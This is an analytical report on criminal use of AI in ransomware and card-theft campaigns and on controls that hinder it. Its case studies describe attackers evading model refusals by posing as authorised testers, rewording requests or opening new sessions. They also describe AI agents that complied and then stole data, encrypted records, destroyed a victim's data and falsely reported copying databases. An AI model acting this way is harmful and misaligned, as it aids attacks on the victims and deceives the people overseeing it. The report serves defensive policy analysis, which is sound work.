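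Some tools do more than answer questions. BruteForceAI uses a language model to analyze login pages so that an attacker can make fewer, better-targeted attempts to log in. A tool like this may be more useful to an experienced affiliate than a chatbot that writes phishing emails, since any ordinary AI service can probably write those with some careful prompting.

### Have any sellers trained their own model?

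Xanthorox relied on commercial AI services and open-source tools, although its sellers presented it as an independent model built for hacking, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that one of the models it used was Google's Gemini, and that criminals steal API keys to run services like this.

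The economics also weigh against these claims. A seller charging $200 a month would need about 2,300 customers for a full year just to cover the $5.5 million in chip rent for a modest training run. Poison Claude had fewer than 900 users, even though it offered much better models at a large discount.

Technical traces can sometimes reveal where a service gets its answers. Okta noticed that a sample response on Ecomagent's website had an identification code pointing to Google's cloud platform. But the code didn't appear when Okta tested the service, so a missing trace doesn't prove that a seller has its own model.

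A seller who claims to have "trained" a model may mean only that they fine-tuned an open-weight one, which is much cheaper and more believable. According to Rapid7, some criminal services run on altered open-weight models. An AI developer can cut off a wrapper by closing its accounts, but it can't shut down a service that runs an altered model on the service's own machines.

### Better models or more privacy?

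The routes differ in who pays and who can see what the group is doing.

| Route | Cost to the group | Who can see its requests | What usually ends the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account under a false name | Nothing, or the official price | The developer | The developer closes the account |
| Stolen key | Nothing, or the thief's price | The developer and perhaps the victim | Somebody notices the unusual use |
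| Reseller | 5–60% of the official price in known cases | The reseller and the developer | The reseller loses its accounts or disappears |
| Criminal wrapper | A few dozen dollars or more | The seller and the developer | The developer cuts off the seller |
| Open-weight model on rented chips | About $17,000–$23,000 a month | Normally only the group | The group stops renting |

For most groups, commercial access is far cheaper than running a model on their own server. At a tenth of the official price, $23,000 would buy $230,000 worth of AI, and the group wouldn't need anyone to maintain a server. It could also use better models than those it could download, though perhaps not the best ones. Poison Claude and Ecomagent offered several of Anthropic's Opus models in the summer of 2026, but neither listed a Mythos or Fable model. But commercial models refuse more requests than altered open-weight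 ones.

The records a developer keeps are a bigger problem for criminals, because they can reveal a lot about a user. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an investigation of suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters. Anthropic connected one French-speaking user to three aliases, ten rented servers and a shop selling stolen card details, and found that this person had searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys.

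These attackers used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain, but stolen keys didn't keep them hidden. The French-speaking user also kept working on the card shop, and a personal project like this can reveal who someone is even when a stolen key conceals who should be paying.

Resellers add some anonymity because they take cryptocurrency and may hide where a request came from. But they can read everything a customer sends and might sell it. ChinaTalk, a newsletter that Okta cites, found that customers' prompts were an important extra source of income for Chinese resellers. A ransomware group that sent a victim's files through a reseller would have to trust it not to sell the data the group was threatening to publish. Resellers also make mistakes, as Poison Claude did when it exposed the location of one of its servers.

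Being cut off by an AI provider matters less to criminals carrying out a quick attack than to a criminal service that has to keep running for its customers. In one breach, the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates went from first access to bulk data theft within hours, so a key that worked for a day could have been enough.

Groups can also divide the work between commercial AI services and rented chips. Hughes and colleagues expected some criminals to use commercial models for requests that wouldn't arouse suspicion. For instance, a ransomware operator could build a web portal with an ordinary subscription, then rent chips for a week when there were stolen files to sort.

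## What have criminal groups done with AI so far?

The first ransomware groups known to use AI asked chatbots for text and code. Since 2025, investigators have also found AI agents searching victims' networks, stealing data and, at least once, encrypting it. Where the evidence shows who chose the targets, it was nearly always people. The most detailed record comes from a campaign against online retailers, in which agents began 105 attacks in six days.

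### From a chatbot to a coding agent

Black Basta's leaked chats contain the earliest evidence of AI use from inside a large ransomware group. RUSI noted that members discussed using ChatGPT for phishing and for fixing faulty tools. Nobody has tied this to a particular victim, and people still ran the attacks.

Anthropic (2025) described an August 2025 case in which an extortionist used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The attacker gave the agent a file of preferred methods, but the agent also made some decisions itself, such as how to get into a network, which data to take and how to word each demand to frighten its particular victim. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

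The attacker hit at least 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies, according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said one person had done work that might once have needed a team. The demands don't show how much the attacker earned, since many victims refuse to pay.

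A year later, in September 2026, Anthropic described a selection of hacking operations. In most of them, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed what it had stolen. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software company and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. Another attacker said they had collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies they were extorting.

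One Russian-speaking criminal in the same report wanted a better model than the public could use. After stealing about 26 GB of data from one victim and trying to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, the criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released. The criminal tried more than a dozen approaches, and all of them failed.

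### What The Gentlemen used

The Gentlemen's chats from November 2025 to April 2026 show members choosing different models for different jobs. KELA reports that they discussed Chinese models, including Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi, Baidu's Ernie and Z.ai's chatbot, for coding and technical questions. The administrator recommended GPT and Claude for writing to victims and joked that the model was playing the negotiator. Ransom-ISAC also found from a file's metadata that the group had made its logo with ChatGPT.

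One member, qbit, shared an uncensored version of Qwen 3.5 with 35 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single H100 for about $500 a week. Another member, Protagor, suggested renting chips through the marketplace Vast.ai so that an uncensored model could go through hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It isn't clear that anyone rented them. A timeline by Ransom-ISAC lists the chips as rented, but the messages it quotes contain only the suggestion.

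The same researchers found no sign in the chats of AI writing malware, exploiting flaws or moving through a victim's network. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because their copy of the chats was missing the channel for tools.

Within two months of the last leaked message, an attacker who probably worked with The Gentlemen was using an AI agent inside victims' networks. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* reports that the attacker used Claude Code in late June 2026 to help break into six organisations, including an Australian energy utility. Gambit Security, the security company that investigated, has medium confidence in the link to The Gentlemen and also connected the attacker to two earlier break-ins.

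The agent ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wasn't Anthropic's strongest model at the time. It picked out the servers worth attacking and, when asked, ranked one victim's databases by importance. It then prepared copies of two databases, and the attacker took one. In another network, Claude refused to continue because it recognised a live system and saw no proof of permission. The attacker started a new session and claimed to have permission, and Claude complied.

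Claude also made mistakes that could have ended the attacker's access to a victim. At the Australian utility, it changed the firewall's settings, after which nobody could reach the firewall. Elsewhere, it left labels and descriptions that could have revealed the attack.

### JADEPUFFER's unpayable ransom

In July 2026, the security company Sysdig reported what it considers the first ransomware attack that a language model ran from beginning to end. Clark (2026) describes how the attacker, which Sysdig named JADEPUFFER, got into a server running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. From there the agent attacked a separate database server, encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note.

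There is strong evidence that an agent did this. The attacker sent more than 600 pieces of code, full of comments explaining their purpose, which people rarely write for code they will use once. After one failed login, it worked out the likely cause and sent a 15-line correction within 31 seconds. It also acted on ordinary prose it found on the server, which a simple scanning program would have ignored.

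There is less evidence that the agent acted without human help. Sysdig couldn't see the agent's instructions or identify its model, and doesn't know where it got the password for the database server. A person may have chosen the victim and supplied the password, so the evidence doesn't support calling the attack "end-to-end".

The attack failed as extortion. The agent displayed the encryption key once and never saved it, so the victim couldn't have recovered the records by paying. The agent claimed to have copied other databases before deleting them, but Sysdig found no sign that it had. The payment address appears as an example in Bitcoin's documentation. The model may have reproduced it from its training data, in which case any ransom could have gone to a stranger.

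JADEPUFFER soon came back with a program designed to encrypt AI models and training data. *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026) reports Sysdig's estimate that retraining each lost model would cost a victim $75,000 to $500,000. When its first attempt to deliver the program failed, the agent went through six scripts in under five and a half minutes until one worked.

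This second attack may not have hurt anyone. It hit the same Langflow server as before, and Clark describes the text the agent read there as planted, which suggests the server was a decoy.

### Aur0ra's division of labour

The people behind the Aur0ra ransomware used AI agents for the middle of an attack and did the beginning and end themselves. In late August 2026, the security company Sophos recovered files from the group's copy of Cursor, an AI coding assistant. Markovic (2026) reports in *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* that the attackers gave the agents stolen logins, a target and an objective. The agents then mapped the network, looked for passwords and moved from machine to machine with little help.

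In some networks, the agents gained control of the system that manages all the accounts. The owners of three of those networks later appeared on Aur0ra's leak site. People still broke into the networks and deployed the ransomware.

The attackers wrote their instructions in Russian, much as a manager would write to a junior colleague. In one, they told the agent to stop guessing administrators' passwords and try something "less noisy". In another, they asked it to find the backup servers. To keep the agent from refusing, they described their work as authorised testing.

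The group first used Anthropic's models almost exclusively, then added Cursor's own model and others from xAI and Moonshot. Sophos thinks the change may have come when the attackers moved from building tools to breaking into networks. Refusals could be another reason. Sophos has high confidence that the group used AI to test whether its tools could evade security software and then passed similar technology to its associates, which is how one skilled member can spread a method through a whole ransomware service.

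### The campaign against online retailers

The most productive known attacker of this kind is a criminal who steals payment-card details from online shops and may be working alone. Gambit Security recovered a server belonging to this attacker. Sela (2026), in *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company*, traces the campaign to July 2026 and says it was still running in late September.

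The attacker used three free, public agent programs and paid for the models through OpenRouter, a service that offers many developers' models through one account.

| Job | Model | Recorded activity |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for flaws in websites | GLM-5.2, later DeepSeek V4 Pro | 146 scans of 138 hosts, 23–31 August |
| Exploiting flaws until it reaches a set goal | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 105 projects, 10–15 September |
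| Coordinating the campaign | Claude Opus 4.6 | 260 sessions |

The scans took 633 hours of machine time over 195 hours, so about three ran at once on average. When a scan found something promising, the attacker could pass it to the exploitation agent, which worked for hours until it reached its goal, it ran out of time, or the attacker stopped it. In one attack, the agent used a flaw in a login page to take complete control of the server, and from there took over the company's blog on another machine.

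The attacker wanted a Claude model for coordination, but newer ones refused, so the attacker settled for Opus 4.6. The attacker typed 1,951 prompts into this program, about seven or eight per session. Most were a few words of Chinese that, for example, asked whether a report contained anything worth pursuing or told the agent to look more closely at part of a site. The attacker mainly decided which leads to follow.

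Between 10 and 15 September, the agents compromised at least 27 companies to varying degrees, or roughly one for every four of the 105 projects. The true rate may be higher because the attacker had deleted the records of 57 projects. Break-ins usually took less than a day. Across the whole campaign, the attacker took at least 600,000 unexpired card details from two companies and put card-stealing code on the websites of five. The agents also got some access to a major American airline and a Fortune 500 hospitality company.

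Gambit checked part of this independently, finding stolen data on the server and card-stealing code on victims' websites. For the rest, it relied on logs and the agents' own reports. Such reports can be wrong, but the ones Gambit could check were accurate. Gambit expects the real total to be higher than its count.

The attacker's own accounts show a mean cost of $25.46 to examine a target, based on 101 completed scans that ranged from $3.13 to $79.31. Most targets didn't lead to a known break-in. The cost per compromised company, which can be estimated from the total bill, is therefore a better figure to compare with other criminal services.

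By 25 August the attacker had spent $7,005.71 in four weeks. The agents then ran for three more weeks at about twice the daily volume, and Sela estimates the full bill at $12,000 to $18,000. The last three weeks therefore cost roughly $5,000 to $11,000, or $240 to $520 a day. At that rate:

six days × $240 to $520 ÷ 27 companies = about $50 to $120 for each compromised company

Access brokers charged an average of $439 per victim in early 2026, so the agents may already be cheaper than buying access, though this comparison leaves out the attacker's time. Brokers also check that the access they sell is useful, while some of these 27 break-ins may have gained only limited access.

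The models cost little compared with what the attacker likely stood to make. Even at $1 each, the 600,000 stolen cards would bring in more than 30 times the highest estimate of that cost.

The attacker instructed the agents to remove traces of the break-in, and in one case this destroyed the victim's data. That does little harm to a card thief who has already copied what they need, but a ransomware group could lose the files it planned to hold for ransom.

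### Affiliates in the autumn of 2026

On 13 September, an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware service was inside the network of a group of British schools. The affiliate linked the schools' separate account systems so that access to one would open others. Baciu noticed that each retry of a failed command came 40 to 101 seconds later, whether the attacker had changed one detail or rewritten everything. Moving on to a new task took minutes. A person working by hand would normally take longer to rewrite a script than to make a small correction, so the pattern suggests that a person chose the tasks and a model handled the retries.

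This is a reasonable inference, but investigators never saw the attacker's computer, so they don't know which model the affiliate used or whether it ran on a private machine. Somebody might even have been copying text between a chatbot and the victim's network. *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities* (Woollacott, 2026) summarises a division of labour in which a person sets objectives and an agent repeats and corrects commands. That account rests on this kind of timing evidence.

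Investigators know much more about affiliates of the INC and Gentlemen services, because the affiliates left seven servers exposed. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the servers held stolen passwords, 46 copies of ransomware and 8,257 AI chat messages from 133 sessions. The original investigation, SOCRadar's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026), describes the affiliates as running a whole system of AI-driven break-ins.

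In one series of ransomware intrusions, the attacker wrote a prompt for each victim and approved every step, while an AI agent carried out the work using commercial models through OpenRouter. When a model refused, the attacker reworded the request as an authorised test rather than switching to another model. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) reports an estimated 62 targeted organisations, which is not a count of those that lost data or paid.

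The affiliates owed much of their success to weak passwords. At one victim, a single reused password opened the remote-access system, the servers, the backups and the security software. The affiliates had mixed results against the better security products, according to their own logs.

LeMagIT's *Ransomware : un affidé Rhysida s'est également mis à l'IA* (2026) reported AI use by an affiliate of the ransomware service Rhysida at the end of November, and reported that the number of ransomware brands with affiliates that use AI keeps growing. Takeda's *Ransomware incidents in Japan in the first half of 2026* (2026) reported that Qilin, another ransomware service, also appeared to use AI.

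### What the cases have in common

Only the retail campaign left a bill for the models, so the table leaves out cost.

| Case | Model and how the attackers reached it | What people did | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Basta, 2023–24 | ChatGPT | Ran the attacks | None tied to AI use |
| Data extortion, 2025 | Claude, through Claude Code | Set the general methods | At least 17 |
| The Gentlemen's chats, 2025–26 | GPT, Claude, Qwen, DeepSeek and others | Ran the attacks | None tied to AI use |
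| Suspected Gentlemen affiliate, June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, through Claude Code | Gave goals and chose what to take | Six, plus two earlier |
| JADEPUFFER, July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | One database server |
| Aur0ra, August 2026 | Claude, Composer, xAI and Moonshot models, including through Cursor | Broke in and deployed the ransomware | Three named on the leak site |
| Online retailers, July–September 2026 | GLM-5.2, two DeepSeek models and Claude Opus 4.6, through OpenRouter | Chose which leads to follow | At least 27 in six days |
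| 3AM affiliate, September 2026 | Unknown | Probably chose each task | A group of British schools |
| INC and Gentlemen affiliates, reported October 2026 | Commercial models, through OpenRouter | Chose victims and approved each step | An estimated 62 targeted |

None of these attackers is known to have trained a model or carried out an attack with a model on their own machines. The retail attacker used open-weight models through OpenRouter rather than running them privately. The Gentlemen came closest to private control when a member shared an uncensored Qwen model, but nobody has linked that model to an attack. Commercial access seems to have been good enough, even though it can leave records.

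The attackers also relied heavily on publicly available software and familiar methods. The 3AM affiliate worked mostly with programs that come with Windows, and JADEPUFFER used weaknesses that had been public for years. The agents helped mainly by reading errors and retrying repeatedly across many targets, which is tedious for a person but costs very little in model fees.

Refusals slowed several attackers but did not stop them. The suspected Gentlemen affiliate had to start a new session, the INC affiliates reworded their requests, and the retail attacker switched to an older model. Only the retail attacker is known to have given up a better model because of refusals.

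People still made the decisions that affected income most, such as which company to attack and when to encrypt its files. Agents may be bad at these decisions, but attackers might also want to keep control of them even if agents could make them well. JADEPUFFER and the retailer whose data an agent destroyed show why a ransomware group would be cautious. A mistake during encryption can make the victim's payment impossible or pointless.

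### Have criminals been slow to adopt AI?

Some criminals have adopted new AI tools within months of their release. Anthropic first released Claude Code in February 2025, and by that August the company had reported that an extortionist had used it against 17 organisations. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, and the retail attacker was running it in bulk by late August. Neither attacker seems to have waited until existing methods became less profitable, which is when Lyne and MacColl would expect criminals to adopt new ones.

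The Gentlemen's core members were slower to adopt agents. Judging by what leaked, they were still using models mainly for coding, questions and messages to victims eight months after Anthropic made the extortion case public. They knew about agents and had money to try them. The group was growing quickly without agents, which fits Lyne and MacColl's argument.

Both can be true because individual affiliates can adopt AI on their own. An affiliate can try an agent in one attack without asking the operator or changing how the service works. A count of "groups" that use AI therefore doesn't distinguish one curious affiliate from a whole organisation. In the second half of 2026, there was public evidence of people using AI while working with six ransomware services: The Gentlemen, Aur0ra, 3AM, INC, Rhysida and Qilin. These are about 5% of the more than 120 brands active in 2025, but they include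 the two that claimed the most victims in early 2026.

These cases also weaken the Cambridge researchers' argument that any really useful criminal application of AI would show up on the forums. An extortionist was already using an agent in 2025, but the posts the researchers collected up to July 2026 contained almost no discussion of running criminal services with agents. Criminals can evidently use AI privately for some time before they discuss it publicly.

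So far, agents have mostly sped up the work affiliates already do. None of the recovered evidence shows an operator replacing affiliates with agents, which would change the business much more.

### How many attacks involve AI?

There is no reliable figure for how many attacks involve AI. A headline number from October 2026 linked AI to 84% of attacks, but "linked to" could mean anything from an agent searching the network to the attacker once asking a chatbot to translate an email. Investigators often can't tell for certain even whether an agent searched the network, as the 3AM case shows, and they can't tell from a well-written email whether a person or an AI wrote it.

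Baciu also cites an unrelated 84% figure that is much easier to interpret. Bitdefender studied about 700,000 security incidents and found that 84% of the severe attacks involved programs already on the victim's machines. Researchers can count these attacks because computers record which programs run, but they have no comparable record of an attacker's use of AI.

A 2025 working paper by researchers from MIT Sloan and the company Safe Security attributed about 80% of recent ransomware attacks to criminals who used AI. Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, objected that the paper labelled almost every major group an AI user without evidence. MIT Sloan then withdrew it.

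Counting all of a group's attacks as AI-driven because one member used AI would greatly exaggerate the number of such attacks, even with good evidence about each group. By KELA's count, Qilin accounted for 17% of publicly claimed ransomware victims between January and May 2026, and The Gentlemen for 10%. Counted this way, those two groups alone would make 27% of claimed victims "AI-driven". The known attack in which a suspected Gentlemen affiliate used an AI agent, in June, involved six organisations.

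Adding up known cases, by contrast, undercounts AI use. The 2026 ransomware cases in the table involve fewer than 100 organisations, many of which the attackers only targeted, while GuidePoint counted 2,760 ransomware victims in the third quarter alone. These figures would put AI agents in a few percent of attacks at most, but a total built from servers that attackers left exposed must miss most of the attackers who secured theirs. The true share is probably between the two estimates, and it depends heavily on whether using AI to draft an email counts.

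### Who ends up in the evidence?

Most of these accounts come from security companies, which sell protection against the attacks they describe. Recovered prompts, stolen data and code on a victim's website are strong evidence that the attacks happened. The companies' interpretations are more open to doubt, particularly claims that a case is the "first" of its kind or that an agent worked alone. Clark, for example, concludes that ransomware no longer requires much skill from an attack in which the victim couldn't have recovered the data by paying.

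Several reports on one case can also make the evidence look broader than it is. Sophos, Gambit Security and CloudSEK all wrote about Aur0ra, but Gambit and CloudSEK apparently worked from the same exposed folder. News stories about the INC affiliates are all based on SOCRadar's investigation. Gambit alone supplied evidence on three of the nine cases in the table.

AI developers can see what attackers type, including attackers who never expose a server, but each developer sees only its own models. Anthropic says its published cases are notable examples rather than typical misuse. Claude appears in five of the nine cases, and only one of those five comes from Anthropic's own reporting. Claude's popularity for coding is a more likely explanation for the other four than unusually weak safeguards, since those attackers also used other companies' models.

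The attackers in the known cases were often careless. The Aur0ra group left a folder open to the internet, and the INC affiliates left seven servers exposed. These cases may therefore make criminals look less competent with AI than they are. But careful attackers may also use AI less, because they already have methods that work and don't want a model making unpredictable changes in a victim's network.

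The gap matters most for private models, which leave no records with an AI developer. If a group also kept outsiders off its machines and corrected the agent's mistakes, its victims might see only ordinary commands arriving unusually fast. The lack of evidence for such groups is therefore only a weak reason to think they don't exist.

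## Which controls on models and computing power hinder criminals most?

Restricting the best closed models to known users probably hinders criminals more than any other control on models, but only until somebody publishes a downloadable model that is about as good. Monitoring and account bans also help, mainly by making a long attack through a commercial service riskier. Once a model's weights are public, a ransomware group can bypass most controls for a few thousand dollars at most.

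A control is worth having if it affects a route criminals use, takes them time or money to get around, and doesn't burden honest users too much. Some of the best-known controls do badly on this test, while a spending limit on access keys does surprisingly well.

### Refusals, filters and bans

Developers of closed models combine refusals, monitoring and bans with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and can block them. OpenAI says it wants its layers of protection to disrupt attackers while giving defenders as much access as possible to the same abilities.

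Those aims conflict because attackers can pretend to be defenders. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies while claiming to be an authorised tester. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. The hacker reworded those requests less aggressively, and the models complied.

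Monitoring a whole account should catch more attackers than judging each request separately, though it may catch them only after the first few break-ins. Uren concludes that nobody can tell criminal hacking from legitimate security work without knowing the user's intent. This is true of a single request, but a developer can also see the account's other requests. An account that breaks into 14 unrelated companies and copies their data looks suspicious whatever the user claims.

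Developers can also block more requests. Anthropic set the classifiers on Fable 5 to stop many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past the limit would still be some distance from anything dangerous. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Stricter blocking also hinders honest users. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter published in a newsletter, describes how Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused a software team's own security requests.

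Monitoring also has a drawback for developers. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) admits that this has hurt it with customers. But those records are what a ransomware affiliate has most reason to fear, because a banned affiliate can buy new access from a reseller within a day but can't delete the developer's evidence.

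### Access for known users only

If a criminal's requests look the same as a defender's, a developer can check who the user is instead. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Anthropic began with Project Glasswing, which in April 2026 gave selected companies and organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, access to Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use.

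Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported in June that OpenAI had made its restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, both more capable and more permissive. A developer can take this risk when it knows who its customers are.

Some evidence suggests that restricting access to models hinders criminals. One extortionist attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed. The resellers Poison Claude and Ecomagent offered several Claude models that summer but no Mythos model. In the main known failure, a contractor's access let outsiders use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Every organisation that joins a restricted-access programme adds logins that someone could steal, so the protection probably weakens as the programme grows.

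Criminals can probably get past ordinary identity checks with forged documents or a verified customer's stolen account. The checks still add a cost to each new account, which matters more to a reseller that needs hundreds of accounts than to an affiliate who needs one.

Restricted programmes also leave out many defenders. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) expected Glasswing to give well-resourced organisations a temporary advantage. A school or small manufacturer is unlikely to get into such a programme, though it benefits indirectly when its software suppliers find and fix flaws.

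### The June 2026 order

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. A briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls the use of export controls on AI models and access to them unprecedented.

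The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it complied with the order by shutting off both models for everyone. It objected that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

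The News International's *Trump Administration likely to unblock Anthropic Fable 5 soon* (2026) reports that on 26 June the government allowed about 100 companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

The order probably did almost nothing to hinder criminals. It lasted 18 days, and Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and every model tested, even the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but it had reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. Four days into the order, Z.ai also released GLM-5.2, a good model that criminals could use for free.

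Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Tom's Hardware objected that the filter leaves the ability in the model, which is true of any filter, and does nothing about undiscovered techniques. The second objection is more serious, because a success rate against one known technique is a poor guide to how the filter would do against a determined attacker with a new one. Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

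The episode led Anthropic and several other companies to draft a scale for how serious a bypass is. It rates a bypass by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. That criterion is a good test for controls on closed models generally, since blocking an ability achieves little if criminals can already download it.

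### Protecting access keys

Stolen keys get criminals past identity checks because the account belongs to a real customer. A spending limit makes each stolen key worth much less. The startup whose monthly bill went from $180 to $82,000 in two days could have set a limit of $500. The attacker who targeted online retailers paid about $25 in model fees to examine each target, so:

$82,000 ÷ $25.46 = about 3,200 targets

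$500 ÷ $25.46 = about 20 targets

Stolen keys would be worth even less to criminals if they expired after a few hours or worked only from the customer's own servers. These controls would be a small inconvenience to honest customers, although a company whose use suddenly grows might lose service until someone raises its limit. AI providers could do the most good by making a low limit the default, since the customers who leave keys exposed are probably also the ones who never change their settings.

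These controls make free and heavily discounted AI scarcer and stop criminals from hiding behind a legitimate customer's name, but a ransomware group can still pay for its own account.

### Securing weights and delaying their release

No criminal group is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights, but securing them still matters because the other controls on closed models depend on it. A thief with a private copy of Mythos 5 could ignore Anthropic's filters, bans and list of approved users. The security that RAND recommends against criminal syndicates mostly inconveniences the developer's own staff, who have to get approval for sensitive work and can't copy files freely.

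Developers of open-weight models can only delay losing control of them. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. It published them after only 11 days, on 25 August, as noze notes.

During the hold, Z.ai let selected security partners use the model. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company planned to reserve the most sensitive exploit features for vetted partners. That restriction can work only on Z.ai's own service. The company acknowledged that it couldn't control how people changed or used the model once its weights were public.

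The 11-day hold did little harm to honest users, but it was also too short to help defenders much. Z.ai published a list of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, which shows that the models are useful for defence, but many companies would have needed longer than 11 days to install the fixes. A hold of several months would help more, but a developer is unlikely to choose one voluntarily because it would let competitors release better models in the meantime.

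### Can training make safeguards hard to remove?

Some researchers have tried to train open-weight models so that later changes can't easily restore harmful abilities, but early results didn't hold up well. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues presented a method called TAR that withstood thousands of steps of hostile retraining in their tests. Later that year, Qi, Wei and colleagues found that fairly small changes to the retraining could defeat it.

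A more promising approach is to leave dangerous knowledge out of pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed documents about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still did badly on questions about those threats after retraining on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. They were more than ten times as resistant to this retraining as models protected by earlier methods, and removing the documents didn't harm their other abilities.

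Even so, the retraining in those tests was cheap. By the usual rule for training costs, it took:

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million = about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

One H100 chip could do that in under nine hours for about $25. Even at a quarter of the assumed speed, it would cost only $100. The method's strength therefore depends mostly on how hard it is to find good text about the missing subject. Such text may be hard to find for biological weapons, but criminals can easily find public material about hacking.

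Removing hacking from the training data would also be awkward because much of it overlaps with ordinary programming and system administration. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and an agent that can search the web could look up much of what it hadn't learned. Filtering seems better suited to preventing biological attacks than to hindering ransomware groups.

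GLM-5.3 is the most relevant test for the models that criminals are likely to download now. Z.ai had used the hold on its release partly to strengthen the model's safeguards, but Anthropic still found that its refusals took few resources to remove. Vonk points out that Anthropic's criticism of the release didn't mention the hold.

### Removing models from hosting sites

Hugging Face could delete the thousands of uncensored models on its platform, or refuse to host new ones. This would mostly affect hobbyists and beginners. A ransomware group could get the models from another site, use a copy that somebody had already downloaded, or remove the safeguards from the official weights itself.

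Hosting sites could remove the official weights too, but then honest users would lose the model. Deleting only the altered versions would avoid that, though it would still inconvenience researchers who study how safeguards fail and security testers who need a model that doesn't refuse requests. It might also push beginners towards less reputable sites, where downloads are more likely to contain malware. That side effect is easier to accept because some of those beginners are would-be criminals.

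Hosts can do more against models rigged to attack their own users, like the five on Hugging Face. Removing these models protects honest users without depriving anyone of a useful tool.

### Customer checks by sellers of computing power

Sellers of computing power are well placed to notice a criminal group that tries to train a large model. A modest training run takes about 1,000 chips for 78 days, and few customers place orders that size. The seller can ask such a customer who owns it, where its money comes from and what it plans to do. Legitimate customers of that size can answer without much trouble.

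A rule that covers only the largest projects would miss such a group. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The modest run takes 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, so it could have been 37 times as large without having to be reported.

Running a downloaded model is far harder to spot. Eight chips are enough to run GLM-5.3, and thousands of small companies rent machines of that size. Even if sellers had to check identities, a group could use a front company, a stolen cloud account or a bulletproof host that ignores the requirement. Stricter checks would make anonymity more expensive, but a group earning millions of dollars could pay for it. Small start-ups and researchers would face the same checks with less money and fewer staff.

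Checking a customer's identity also doesn't reveal what the customer is doing. A seller could find out more by looking inside rented machines, but this could expose honest customers' trade secrets and personal data. Sellers can watch for warning signs without looking inside, such as an old account that suddenly asks for AI chips. One intruder used a victim's cloud account to make such a request.

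### Do criminals just use something else?

The main objection to these controls is that criminals blocked from one model or route will move to another. The retail attacker switched to an older Claude model because newer ones refused, and the Aur0ra group added models from other developers, possibly for the same reason. Uren calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors an unwinnable battle and wants governments to focus on securing computer systems. Saxe also wants the debate to move beyond denying attackers frontier models.

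Most known attackers could keep using the model they wanted. The hacker with more than 1,000 sessions and the INC affiliates got past refusals by rewording their requests. Refusals therefore hindered them less than having to switch models would have.

When refusals do push criminals to another model, they lose some capability. The retail attacker ended up coordinating attacks with Opus 4.6, which was about as good at hacking as the free GLM-5.2, so the refusals took away only the advantage of a newer closed model. No control on closed models can achieve much more than this. If downloadable models are four to seven months behind closed ones, a perfect control would set criminals back by roughly that long.

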